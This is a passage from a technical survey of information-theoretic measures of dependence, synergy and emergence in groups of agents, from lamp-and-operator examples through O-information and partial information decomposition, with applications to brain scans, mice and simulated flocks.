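Here $X$ is the lamp, $M$ is whatever the operator receives from the lookout, and $A$ is the operator's action. Once $M$ is known, $X$ adds no information about $A$, so $X$ and $M$ together carry exactly $I(M;A)$ bits about $A$. $X$ alone cannot carry more than that, which gives the first inequality. The same argument in reverse gives the second. Passing information along can lose some of it but cannot add any. For example, if the lookout reports the wrong state one time in ten and the operator mishears one time in ten, each stage preserves 0.53 bits, but the operator's action carries only 0.32 bits about the lamp.

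So if the pair removes 1 bit, at least 1 bit must have passed from the lookout to the operator. An observer can conclude this without intercepting the message or knowing whether it was a word, a cough or a well-timed pause. If the message went through a chain of people, every link must have carried at least 1 bit.

The conclusion holds only if the operator has no other source of information about the lamp. If the lamp follows a timetable that the operator has memorized, the operator needs no message. If the operator can partly see the lamp, the guarantee shrinks by the amount of information that view provides. An operator who can correctly tell nine times in ten whether the lamp is on already has 0.53 bits, so a perfect result guarantees only that the lookout supplied the other 0.47.

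Whether the same data imply that agents communicated can depend on what each agent could see. In the example of the two independent lamps, if each caretaker sees only the lamp that the other controls and both lamps still always end up off, each must have told the other at least 1 bit. Yet the record of lamps and presses is the same as when they worked separately, and the mutual information between their presses is still zero.

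| Group | Entropy removed (bits) | Mutual information between two members' presses (bits) | Least information passed between members (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two caretakers who each see their own lamp | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two caretakers who each see only the other's lamp | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ten caretakers with lamps on one circuit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A lookout and an operator | 1 | Not defined (one button) | 1 |

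An observer can therefore use the theorem to show that a group and its world share information. To show that the group's members are coupled to each other, the observer must also know what each member can see and do.

### Measuring the coupling directly

An identity that Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, uses to analyse pairs of agents shows why the group's total is not enough. He applies it to the state that follows the agents' actions, but it holds for any three variables, so we can use it for the initial state $X$:

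$$I(A,B;X) = I(A;X) + I(B;X) + I(A;B \mid X) - I(A;B)$$

For two caretakers with lamps on the same circuit, the terms on the right are 1 + 1 + 0 − 1, which sum to 1 bit. For the pair in which one presses at random and the other corrects the result, they are 0 + 0 + 1 − 0, also 1 bit. The theorem bounds the total, which is the same whether both agents have the same information, as in the first pair, or have information only in combination, as in the second.

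An observer who has a record of the messages can instead measure how much they affect what the recipients do. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, models who sends messages to whom separately from how actions affect the physical system. He trains one program to predict an agent's next action from the agent's own situation, and another to predict it from both that situation and the messages the agent received. The second program's improvement over the first, in bits, estimates how much information the messages add about the action. Like transfer entropy, this measure leaves out anything that could already be predicted from the recipient's own situation.

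Dubnov tested this on a simulated walker with four limbs that receive one another's force readings. Sharing these readings improved predictions by 0.34 bits per action when the walker was intact, and by 2.28 bits when a limb had failed and central guidance had dropped out. The second figure is uncertain because its standard deviation across retrained predictors was 2.32 bits. The effect on performance was clearer, since after losing a limb the walker strayed from its path by 1.50 units on average, compared with 2.19 for a version in which each limb received only its own reading. Dubnov also conjectures a minimum rate of information for distributed control of unstable systems.

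### Two agents acting on one world

The theorem deals with information that goes from the world into a group's actions. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied the opposite direction, asking how much two agents' actions can determine what happens next. They used the multiple-access channel, a telecommunications model in which several transmitters share one receiver, like phones connected to the same mast. The agents choose actions $A$ and $B$, which lead to a state of the world $R$ with probabilities $p(r \mid a,b)$.

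The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between its input and output that any choice of input probabilities can produce. Capdepuy and colleagues compare two capacities:

$$\text{Cap}_{\text{total}} = \max_{p(a)\,p(b)} I(A,B;R) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Cap}_{\text{joint}} = \max_{p(a,b)} I(A,B;R)$$

The total capacity allows only independent actions, while the joint capacity also allows correlated ones. The joint capacity is therefore at least as large as the total capacity, and the difference is the capacity that coordination can add.

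For example, suppose the world outputs 0 if both agents choose 0, outputs 1 if both choose 1, and outputs a random bit if they disagree. Independent agents can convey at most 0.5 bits per round, because they disagree half the time. Agents that always match can convey 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues sampled worlds from a grid of about 1.5 million, each with two actions per agent and four outcomes, and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity. They conjecture that this is a general limit but have no proof.

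Agents can sometimes gain more bits of capacity by coordinating than the mutual information between their choices. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the world shows only how many chose 1. With independent fair choices, the counts 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the capacity is 1.5 bits. If the agents match two times in three, the three counts become equally likely and the capacity rises to 1.585 bits. The gain is 0.085 bits, while the mutual information is 0.082 bits.

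Capdepuy and colleagues say that the reason is unclear and suggest that the shared information might somehow count twice. A short calculation that is not in their paper accounts for the numbers. An answer of 1 doesn't show which agent chose 1, so 1 bit is lost. Coordination makes that answer less common, which reduces the average loss by 0.167 bits per round. It also makes the agents' joint choices less varied, which removes 0.082 bits. The gain is the difference between these two amounts, and it can be larger than the amount removed.

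The definitions of these capacities also give a test for dependence. If a pair's actions convey more than the total capacity, the actions cannot be independent. Suppose two agents in the world that rewards matching reproduce a random string of bits without errors. They convey 1 bit per round, twice what independent agents could, so their actions must be correlated. But the correlation may come entirely from the string, which both agents have read.

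Capdepuy and colleagues prove a more general limit on what a shared source can add. Let $S$ be everything the two agents have in common, such as an instruction or a shared history, and suppose it is the only cause of their correlation. Given $S$, the agents act independently, so the largest possible value of $I(A,B;R \mid S)$ is the total capacity. Coordination through a shared source lets the agents have more effect on the world, but it does not let them add more information of their own, and in the string example they add none.

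A shared source can still help agents take turns. If the world outputs the XOR of two agents' choices, its capacity is 1 bit whether or not they coordinate. If a public coin decides which agent acts freely and which keeps its choice fixed, each can send half a bit per round on average. Capdepuy found that the agents could not achieve this combination of rates without a shared source.

How much coordination matters can also depend on small details of what the agents are able to do. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line of tiles where they could not occupy the same tile. When the agents could only move left or right, coordination added nothing at any of the distances tested. The results changed when they could also stay still:

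| Empty tiles between the agents | Capacity with independent actions (bits) | Capacity with coordination (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Coordination helped only when the agents were close enough to get in each other's way, and even then the gain was under 0.1 bits. The model covers two agents with perfect sensors for one step from a known starting position. Capdepuy and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend beyond this case.

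### Agents that seek influence

An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does. If chance plays no part in the outcomes, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Someone in a room with four unlocked doors to different places has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone locked in a cell has none.

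Researchers have used empowerment as a goal for simulated agents, to see what kinds of groups form when nobody gives them a task. In his thesis, Capdepuy searched for the grid arrangements that gave agents the most empowerment, and found regular patterns such as checkerboards and lines. Agents that each pursued their own empowerment also formed complex structures, but they often did badly because they crowded together until many could hardly move.

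*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiple-access channel with an interference channel. Each agent's receiver is its own future state, and the other agents' actions count as noise. The method approximates the dynamics as linear and limits each agent's total effort, which the agent directs to where its actions have the clearest effect. The agents adjust their strategies in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can increase its empowerment by changing only its own strategy. The agents exchange no messages, but the program calculates their strategies together from the state of the whole group, so they use more information than a bird in a flock would have.

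In one experiment, two motorized pendulums were joined by an elastic tendon. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright, though each generally had less empowerment than the dominant pendulum in an unequal pair.

The other experiment used 125 agents in a version of the Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking in which agents move at constant speed and tend to align their direction with their neighbours'. When the agents followed only these rules, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and the agents' average empowerment fell as each lost control over its own heading. When each agent also steered to maximize its empowerment, the flock split into two bands moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

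The usual measure of order in such flocks is the length of the average heading, which is 1 when all the agents move the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out. It stayed near 0 for the two bands, even though agents within each band were probably closely aligned with their neighbours. This measure alone would not have distinguished the bands from agents moving at random.

Agents that keep their options open do not always form bands. Shah and colleagues point out that in earlier simulations, agents that maximized the number of different views they could reach formed a single, aligned flock. The outcome also depends on whose empowerment the agents maximize. In a flock of 100, when all the other agents maximized one leader's empowerment, they aligned with one another and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

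## Measuring dependence across a whole group

Mutual information compares two agents at a time. With three or more agents, an observer could calculate it for every pair, but some groups follow a strict rule that does not show up in any pair.

Suppose three switches control a staircase lamp, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Two people leave their switches up or down at random, and a third person then sets the last switch so that the lamp is off. If we write 1 for up and 0 for down, the positions are equally likely to be 000, 011, 101 or 110, and the third is the XOR of the other two. For any two switches, all four combinations are equally likely, so their mutual information is zero, but together they determine the position of the remaining switch. Three agents whose choices fit this pattern form a parity triple, so called because the number of 1s is always even.

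Adding up the mutual information of each pair can also overstate the group's total dependence. If three agents always make the same choice between two equally likely options, each of the three pairs has 1 bit of mutual information, for a sum of 3 bits. The total dependence is only 2 bits, because knowing one agent's choice removes 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the other two.

Several measures extend mutual information to whole groups. They all use the entropies of the group and its parts, but they rank different groups as the most organized.

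### Total correlation

Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960. It is the sum of the members' entropies minus the entropy of the whole group:

$$TC = \sum_{i=1}^n H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

For a group of any size, this measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the actual group and a hypothetical group of independent members. For two agents, it equals the mutual information.

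Suppose each of three agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that their entropies sum to 3 bits. If they choose independently, the joint entropy is also 3 bits and the total correlation is 3 − 3 = 0. If all three always make the same choice, the joint entropy is 1 bit and the total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A parity triple has four equally likely outcomes, so its joint entropy is 2 bits and its total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

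Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) show in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* that total correlation can also be calculated by adding agents one at a time. Each new agent contributes its mutual information with all those already in the group. If three agents hold copies of the same random bit, the second and third contribute 1 bit each. In a parity triple, the second contributes nothing and the third contributes 1 bit.

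Total correlation is highest when each agent's behaviour is varied but any one agent's choice reveals everyone else's. For $n$ agents with two options each, the maximum is $n-1$ bits, reached when they all copy one another. The measure does not show how the dependence is arranged. A parity triple and a group in which two agents copy each other while the third ignores them both have 1 bit.

### Dual total correlation

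Dual total correlation, which Te Sun Han introduced in 1978, starts from the entropy of the whole group and subtracts whatever belongs to single members:

$$DTC = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_{i=1}^n H(X_i \mid X_{-i})$$

Here $X_{-i}$ stands for the choices of everyone except agent $i$, so $H(X_i \mid X_{-i})$ is the uncertainty about agent $i$'s choice that remains once all the others are known. Rosas and colleagues prefer to call the result "binding entropy", because it is the part of the group's entropy that its members share.

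Three independent agents have 3 bits of joint entropy, but each agent's choice still has 1 bit of entropy when the other two are known, so the dual total correlation is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. With copies or a parity triple, any two agents' choices determine the third, so the dual total correlation equals the joint entropy, which is 1 bit for copies and 2 bits for the parity triple.

*Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* (Varley, Pope and colleagues, 2023) points out that dual total correlation is low both when a group is completely random and when it is completely synchronized. If ten agents all copy the same random choice of 0 or 1, their total correlation is 9 bits but their dual total correlation is only 1 bit. If they instead choose at random except that the number of 1s must be even, total correlation is 1 bit and dual total correlation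 is 9. Dual total correlation is therefore highest when a group's joint behaviour is varied but the rest of the group determines what each member does. It cannot distinguish three agents making the same random choice from a pair that does so alongside an independent third agent, since both groups score 1 bit.

### Interaction information

Interaction information, which McGill introduced in 1954, measures how much the dependence between two agents falls when the observer learns what a third one did:

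$$I(A;B;C) = I(A;B) - I(A;B \mid C)$$

It does not matter which agent counts as the third. Some authors reverse the sign.

Two examples from the first section give the extreme values of interaction information for binary choices. The choices of the two agents that copied a public coin, together with the coin, are three copies of the same bit, so their interaction information is 1 − 0 = +1 bit. The two independent agents and the referee who announced whether they matched form a parity triple, with interaction information of 0 − 1 = −1 bit. The measure is positive when redundancy (information that several members each carry on their own) outweighs synergy, and negative when synergy outweighs redundancy.

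Interaction information can be zero even when some agents depend on each other. If A and B copy each other and C ignores them, learning C's choice does not change how much A and B depend on each other, so the interaction information is 1 − 1 = 0.

For larger groups, the definition adds and subtracts the entropies of every subset $\gamma$ of the members:

$$I(X_1;\dots;X_n) = -\sum_{\gamma} (-1)^{|\gamma|} H(X^{\gamma})$$

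With four or more agents, this measure no longer gives the balance between redundancy and synergy. Four identical agents score +1 bit, but so do four agents that together always produce an even number of 1s. With five agents, the even-number group scores −1 bit again, and its sign keeps alternating as more agents are added.

### O-information

Rosas and colleagues solve this problem by subtracting dual total correlation from total correlation:

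$$\Omega = TC - DTC$$

James and Crutchfield called this quantity "enigmatic information", and Rosas and colleagues later renamed it O-information, short for "information about Organisational structure". It is 0 − 0 = 0 for three independent agents, 2 − 1 = +1 bit for three copies, and 1 − 2 = −1 bit for a parity triple. For three agents it equals the interaction information, but its sign keeps the same meaning in larger groups. With $n$ agents that have two options each, its maximum is $n-2$ bits, which only copies reach, and its minimum is $-(n-2)$ bits, which only parity groups reach.

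Varley and colleagues rewrite the formula to show what happens when an observer leaves one member out:

$$\Omega = (2-n)\,TC(X) + \sum_{i=1}^n TC(X_{-i})$$

If the observer leaves out one of three copies, the other two still match and have 1 bit of total correlation, so the O-information is −2 + 3 × 1 = +1. If the observer leaves out one member of a parity triple, the other two look independent, so the O-information is −1 + 0 = −1. Dependence that disappears when any one member is missing makes the O-information negative.

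A negative value can also occur when every pair is correlated. Suppose that A tends to agree with both B and C, but B and C tend to disagree with each other. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) finds that three variables with this pattern of correlations are always dominated by synergy. B and C together then provide more information about A than the sum of what each provides separately.

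O-information also takes fairly little computation. For 20 agents it requires 41 entropies, whereas interaction information requires the entropies of more than a million subsets. But one of the 41 is the joint entropy of the whole group, which is hard to estimate from a short record.

### Tononi–Sporns–Edelman complexity

In 1994, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure for brains, whose regions specialize in different things but also work together. It compares dependence at every scale, from single members up to the whole group:

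$$TSE = \sum_{k=1}^n \left[\frac{k}{n}\,TC(X) - \langle TC \rangle_k\right]$$

The term $\langle TC \rangle_k$ is the average total correlation of all subsets with $k$ members. The other term is the total correlation a subset of that size would have if total correlation grew in proportion to size. The TSE complexity is therefore high when agents look nearly independent in small subsets but not in the whole group.

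For three copies, single agents contribute 2/3 − 0, pairs contribute 4/3 − 1, and the whole group contributes 2 − 2, for a total of 1 bit. For a parity triple, the corresponding contributions are 1/3 − 0, 2/3 − 0 and 1 − 1, which also total 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues show that for any three agents the measure equals $(TC + DTC)/3$, so it cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy in these cases.

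All values in the table are in bits. The "unshared entropy" is the total subtracted when calculating dual total correlation. The O-information column also gives the interaction information.

| Three agents | Sum of entropies | Joint entropy | Unshared entropy | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information | TSE complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
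| Copies | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Parity triple | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Copying pair and an independent agent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All always choose 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Acting as one or contributing different parts

Total correlation is highest for the copies, and dual total correlation is highest for the parity triple. People use "organized" for both kinds of dependence, so we can't settle mathematically which group is more organized. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, find the same ambiguity in the word "integration". It can mean oneness, which they identify with redundancy, or cooperation between complementary parts, which they identify with synergy.

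The argument for calling copies organized is that they behave as a unit, like soldiers marching in step, and that the unit survives the loss of a member. If one of three copies starts choosing at random, the other two still match and the total correlation is 1 bit. If one member of a parity triple starts choosing at random, all three become independent and every measure falls to zero. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a general trade-off, in which redundancy makes a system robust and synergy makes it efficient but fragile.

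The argument against counting copies as organized is that the second and third add no information to the first. Three copies together can produce only two different outcomes, while a parity triple can produce four. Copies may also never have interacted, like the ten caretakers whose lamps were on one circuit. Riedl and Rosas argue that identical parts can provide only redundant information, and that a system is emergent only if it has synergy.

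But synergy does not show that every member contributed. On the staircase, two people ignored each other and the third did all the adjusting. The statistics would be the same if a different person had done the adjusting, or if someone outside the group had told all three where to set their switches. As with pairs of agents, statistical dependence alone does not identify its cause (Pérez-Reche, 2026, *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*).

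Dividing up the work doesn't always produce synergy either. If three cooks share three jobs and each always does the same one, every measure is zero, as with any fixed plan. If they instead draw lots each night so that every job has one cook, each cook's job has an entropy of 1.58 bits and the joint entropy is 2.58 bits. The total correlation is 2.17 bits, the dual total correlation is 2.58 bits, and the O-information is −0.42 bits. Synergy outweighs redundancy, but by less than in a parity triple, because seeing one cook at the stove rules out that job for the other two.

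### When redundancy and synergy cancel

O-information measures only the net balance between redundancy and synergy. Suppose three agents each make two separate choices in every round. They copy one another on the first choice and form a parity triple on the second. Their O-information is +1 − 1 = 0, the same as for independent agents, though their choices are closely linked. Rosas and colleagues call this "destructive interference".

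Changes in O-information are ambiguous for the same reason. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) points out that when an already negative O-information falls further, synergy may have increased, redundancy may have decreased, or both. To reduce the ambiguity, it also calculates the S-information, $TC + DTC$, which equals the sum of each member's mutual information with all the others. The S-information is 6 bits for the three agents with two choices and zero for independent agents, so it shows that the three agents are not independent.

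The sum does not always help, as the following groups of six agents show. Each agent again chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all values are in bits.

| Six agents | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | Interaction information | O-information | TSE complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies | 5 | 1 | +1 | +4 | 2.5 |
| Parity across all six | 1 | 5 | +1 | −4 | 2.5 |
| Three separate copying pairs | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
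| Three copies and a separate parity triple | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Four overlapping parity triples | 3 | 3 | +2 | 0 | 4.3 |

The S-information is 6 bits in every row. None of the measures can distinguish three copying pairs from three copies alongside a parity triple. Counting dependent pairs does not help either, since both groups have exactly three pairs with 1 bit of mutual information. An observer would have to examine smaller sets of agents to tell the two groups apart. In the mixed group, one set of three has an O-information of +1 and another has −1, while in the group of pairs every set of three has zero.

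In the last row, redundancy and synergy involve the same choices. Agents A, B and C choose at random, D plays the XOR of A and B, E that of B and C, and F that of A and C. An observer can work out A's choice from those of B and D, or from those of C and F. This information is redundant because two different pairs provide it, and synergistic because neither member of a pair provides any of it alone. The O-information is zero, and so is the mutual information of every pair, even though any three choices determine the other three unless one of the three is the XOR of the other two.

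The TSE complexity is highest for this group, which fits its purpose of finding groups that look independent in small parts but not as a whole. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes the measure as low for both independent and fully synchronized systems, with a peak in between. That peak cannot appear with three binary agents, because copies already reach the maximum of 1 bit. With six agents, copies score well below the overlapping triples. They also score below three pairs with no connection to one another, so a high value does not show that the group is a single unit.

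Separating redundancy from synergy, instead of subtracting one from the other, requires a further decomposition of the information.

### Synergy in the brain

Varley and colleagues applied these measures to two sets of functional MRI brain scans from people at rest. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Researchers usually study such data by correlating pairs of brain regions.

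Across 100,000 random sets of ten brain regions, the correlation between TSE complexity and $TC + DTC$ was 0.998 in one dataset and 0.999 in the other. Artificial groups with the same S-information can differ greatly in TSE complexity, but such differences hardly appeared in the real data. In these brains, TSE complexity mostly measured the overall strength of dependence and could not show whether redundancy or synergy was responsible.

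O-information did separate them. Sets of regions with negative values were widespread across the cortex. Varley and colleagues then searched for the sets with the most synergy using simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting ones that make the result worse. These sets typically had about ten regions and drew on several of the brain's known networks. Analyzing pairs of regions did not reveal them. The calculations assume that the signals follow a Gaussian distribution, under which pairwise correlations determine all the values. The reported synergy is therefore a pattern in how the pairwise correlations fit together, like that of the agent who agrees with two opponents, rather than a parity rule that leaves every pair independent.

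### Groups of mice

In *High-order social interactions in groups of mice*, Shemesh, Sztainberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether the behaviour of a group follows from that of its pairs. They put 17 groups of four mice in an arena with nests, feeders and other objects, dyed their fur in different fluorescent colours, and filmed them for 12 hours a night over four nights. They divided the arena into ten regions and defined the state of a group at any moment as the region each mouse was in.

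There are 10,000 possible lists of the four mice's locations. In a typical group, about 2,000 of them occurred, whereas mice with the same individual preferences but no dependence on one another would have produced about 4,000. Knowing one mouse's location typically removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about another's. Knowing the locations of all three other mice removed 25% on average, and in some cases the three together removed more than twice the sum of what each removed separately.

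Shemesh and colleagues then divided each group's total correlation into contributions from pairs, triples and all four mice. To find the contribution of pairs, they constructed the most random distribution of locations that matched the statistics of every pair, and calculated how much lower its entropy was than that of independent mice. They then did the same for triples and measured the further drop. By this method, pairs account for all of the total correlation in three copies and none of it in a parity triple. For the mice, pairs accounted for 57.2% on average, and pairs and triples together for 92.8%.

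They fitted their models to a random half of the data and tested them on the other half. This is a weaker check than it sounds, because the two halves contain many nearly identical moments. They sampled locations about four times a second, and mice often stay where they are for longer than the time between samples.

Chen, Winiarski and colleagues reached a different conclusion with larger groups in *Modeling collective behavior in groups of mice housed under semi-naturalistic conditions* (2025). They let 10 to 15 mice move freely between four connected compartments for ten days and tracked them with electronic tags. Mice sleep in a pile, so their locations depend on the time of day. The analysis therefore covered only the six most active hours of each day.

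A model based on pairs correctly predicted how often particular sets of three mice would be in the same compartment. Adding interactions among three mice produced signs of overfitting to the training data. Chen and colleagues also found that simple pairwise statistics can exaggerate social ties, because two mice with no attraction to each other may often be together if both are attached to a third.

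The two results do not necessarily conflict. Shemesh and colleagues recorded whether a mouse was inside a nest, on top of it or at a feeder, while Chen and colleagues recorded only which compartment it was in. A rule about who uses the feeder while two others are in the nest could appear in the first record but not in the second. The amount of dependence beyond pairs is therefore partly a result of how finely the observer describes each animal's behaviour.

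## Synergy, redundancy and emergence over time

O-information measures the balance between redundancy and synergy, but not the amount of either. To measure them separately, an observer has to choose a target variable that the group's members carry information about, then divide that information into parts. If the target is the group's next state, the same method can test for emergence, in the narrow sense that the current state of the whole group predicts something about its future that no single member's state predicts alone.

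### Four parts and three equations

Suppose someone posts an encrypted letter in one envelope and its key in another. Neither envelope alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal all of it. If the sender puts the same unencrypted letter in both envelopes, either one is enough. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) uses these two cases to introduce partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer (2010) proposed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

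PID treats the envelopes as sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the message as the target, $Y$. It splits the sources' information about the target into four parts: their redundancy, their synergy, and the unique information of each source, which the other does not provide. The parts have to add up to three mutual informations:

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 \\ I(X_2;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2 \\ I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn} \end{aligned}$$

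An observer can calculate the left sides from data, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Someone has to define one part by choice, usually redundancy, and the equations then give the others. They fix only the balance:

$$\text{Syn} - \text{Red} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y)$$

Williams and Beer use the term "interaction information" for this balance, synergy minus redundancy. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one in the previous section, so synergy counts as positive. The difference doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined, so a definition that adds a bit to redundancy also adds a bit to synergy.

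The simplest definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets redundancy equal to the information of the less informative source:

$$\text{Red}_{\text{MMI}} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

Williams and Beer's own definition, $I_{\min}$, makes the comparison separately for each value of the target and then takes the average:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i), \qquad I(Y{=}y;X_i) = \sum_x p(x \mid y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

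The second formula gives the specific information, which is how much a source reduces the surprise of one particular outcome, on average.

An example equivalent to one of theirs shows how the definitions differ. A parcel is in one of three rooms with equal probability. Agent A has looked in the first room and agent B in the second. Each has 0.92 bits of information about the parcel's location, and together they have all 1.58 bits. Under MMI, the redundancy is 0.92 bits, neither agent has unique information, and the synergy is 0.67 bits.

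For $I_{\min}$, suppose the parcel is in A's room. A has found it, which gives 1.58 bits, while B has only ruled out its own room, which gives 0.58 bits. The smaller figure is also 0.58 bits when the parcel is in either of the other rooms, so the redundancy is 0.58 bits. Each agent then has 0.33 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.33 bits. This result seems closer to the truth than MMI's, since the agents looked in different places. MMI can never give unique information to both sources, because it counts all of the less informative source's information as shared.

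### Following information through time

To apply PID to a group's behaviour over time, we can take two agents' present choices as the sources and the pair of their next choices as the target. This shows where the information about the future comes from, but not which agent ends up with it. In *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the target in the same way as the sources. Information can start in any of PID's four parts and end in any of them, which gives 16 combinations. Only 15 equations constrain these 16 quantities, so this decomposition also needs one quantity to be defined by choice.

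They illustrate it with three pairs of agents that choose 0 or 1. In one pair, A chooses at random and B repeats A's last choice. In another, A plays the XOR of both agents' last choices while B chooses at random. In the third, both choose at random except that the pair keeps its parity, the XOR of their two choices. An older measure called whole-minus-sum integrated information compares how well the pair predicts its future with how well each agent predicts its own:

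$$\Phi_{\text{WMS}} = I(X_t;X_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_{i,t};X_{i,t+1})$$

It is 1 bit for all three pairs, but the 16-part decomposition distinguishes them. When B repeats A, information unique to A becomes unique to B, which Mediano and colleagues call transfer. When A plays the XOR, synergy becomes unique information, which they call downward causation. In the pair that keeps its parity, the synergy persists. These names describe patterns of prediction, which can be found without intervening in the system.

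The whole-minus-sum measure can be negative. If both agents hold the same lasting bit, the pair predicts 1 bit of its future and each agent predicts 1 bit of its own, so the measure is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The formula subtracts the shared bit twice, and Mediano and colleagues add it back once, which gives zero. In a simulation of a whole human brain, the original measure fell sharply below zero near the coupling strength that best matched recordings from awake people, while the corrected measure had a positive peak there.

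In this decomposition, transfer entropy is the sum of four of the 16 parts. Only one of these is information that leaves one agent and arrives in the other. Mediano and colleagues examined recordings of 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia* and found more transfer entropy from breathing to heart rate than in the opposite direction. Most of it was synergy that became unique information, and the pure-transfer part did not differ significantly between the two directions. In the pair that keeps its parity, transfer entropy is zero both ways, even though the pair's present predicts its future.

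### Three tests of emergence

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses PID to define emergence. A macro signal, $V_t$, is a variable computed from the whole group, such as its total or its parity. It is emergent if it carries information about the group's future that no single member carries. Riedl and Rosas describe three ways to test for this, taken from the review *Greater than the parts* (2021).

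The unique-information criterion applies the definition directly:

$$\text{Un}(V_t;X_{t+1} \mid X_t) > 0$$

The quantity compares $V_t$ with each member separately, not with the group's full state, which already contains everything in $V_t$. Calculating it requires the joint statistics of the whole group, and estimating those usually takes more data than is available.

Researchers can measure emergence capacity without a macro signal. Rosas and colleagues prove that a group has at least one emergent signal exactly when its members' present states carry synergy about its next state. In practice, researchers often calculate this synergy for every pair of members and take the median. But pairs can miss larger patterns. If three agents keep their joint parity the same from one step to the next and otherwise choose at random, every pair has zero synergy about its own next choices.

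The practical criterion compares how well the macro signal predicts itself with how well the members predict it:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^n I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

If $\Psi$ is positive, the signal is emergent under any definition of redundancy that meets a short list of conditions, so the observer does not need to choose one. A value of zero or below is inconclusive. The calculation involves only two variables at a time, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to group size.

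Suppose two agents always match in half the runs of an experiment and always differ in the other half. Their individual choices are random in every round. Let $V$ be their parity. Whether they match now reveals whether they will match in the next round, so $V$ predicts itself perfectly, but neither agent's choice alone reveals anything about it. Therefore

$$\Psi = 1 - 0 - 0 = +1 \text{ bit}$$

The observer has to pool many runs to get this result. Within a single run the parity never changes, so it has no entropy and $\Psi$ is zero. The agents must communicate within each round or share a source of random numbers to coordinate their new choices.

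Now suppose a coin toss sets one bit at the start of each run, and ten agents all play that bit in every round. If $V$ is their common choice, it predicts itself perfectly, but so does each of the ten agents:

$$\Psi = 1 - 10 = -9 \text{ bits}$$

This large negative score can hide synergy. Suppose each of the ten agents also makes a second choice, which is random except that the parity of the group's second choices stays the same over time. If $V$ includes both the common bit and this parity, $\Psi$ is 2 − 10 = −8 bits, although the parity is as emergent as it was for two agents. If $V$ is the parity alone, $\Psi$ is +1 bit. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion can subtract the same redundant information once for every member. For groups with a lot of redundancy, Riedl and Rosas suggest a corrected version from *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026).

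Rosas and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre as the macro signal. $\Psi$ was positive only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was moderate. When it was strong, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. Without it, they circled a slowly moving centre that was easy to predict but could also be predicted from the individual birds.

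The macro signal must also depend only on the members' recorded states. If it includes something from outside, such as the weather, its past can predict its future even when the members have no influence on it. This is why, when Rosas and colleagues analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, their macro signal was the wrist position that a program predicted from those recordings, not the wrist's actual position.

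### Two agents that never interact

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random at the start of a run and then repeat their own choice in every round. They never interact, and their choices are independent. A test for organization should give zero, but the emergence capacity of this pair is 1 bit under both MMI and $I_{\min}$.

The agents' present choices together determine both next choices, which is 2 bits of information. Each agent alone provides 1 bit. MMI defines redundancy as the smaller of the two agents' amounts, so the redundancy is 1 bit and neither agent has unique information. By the equations, the remaining bit is synergy.

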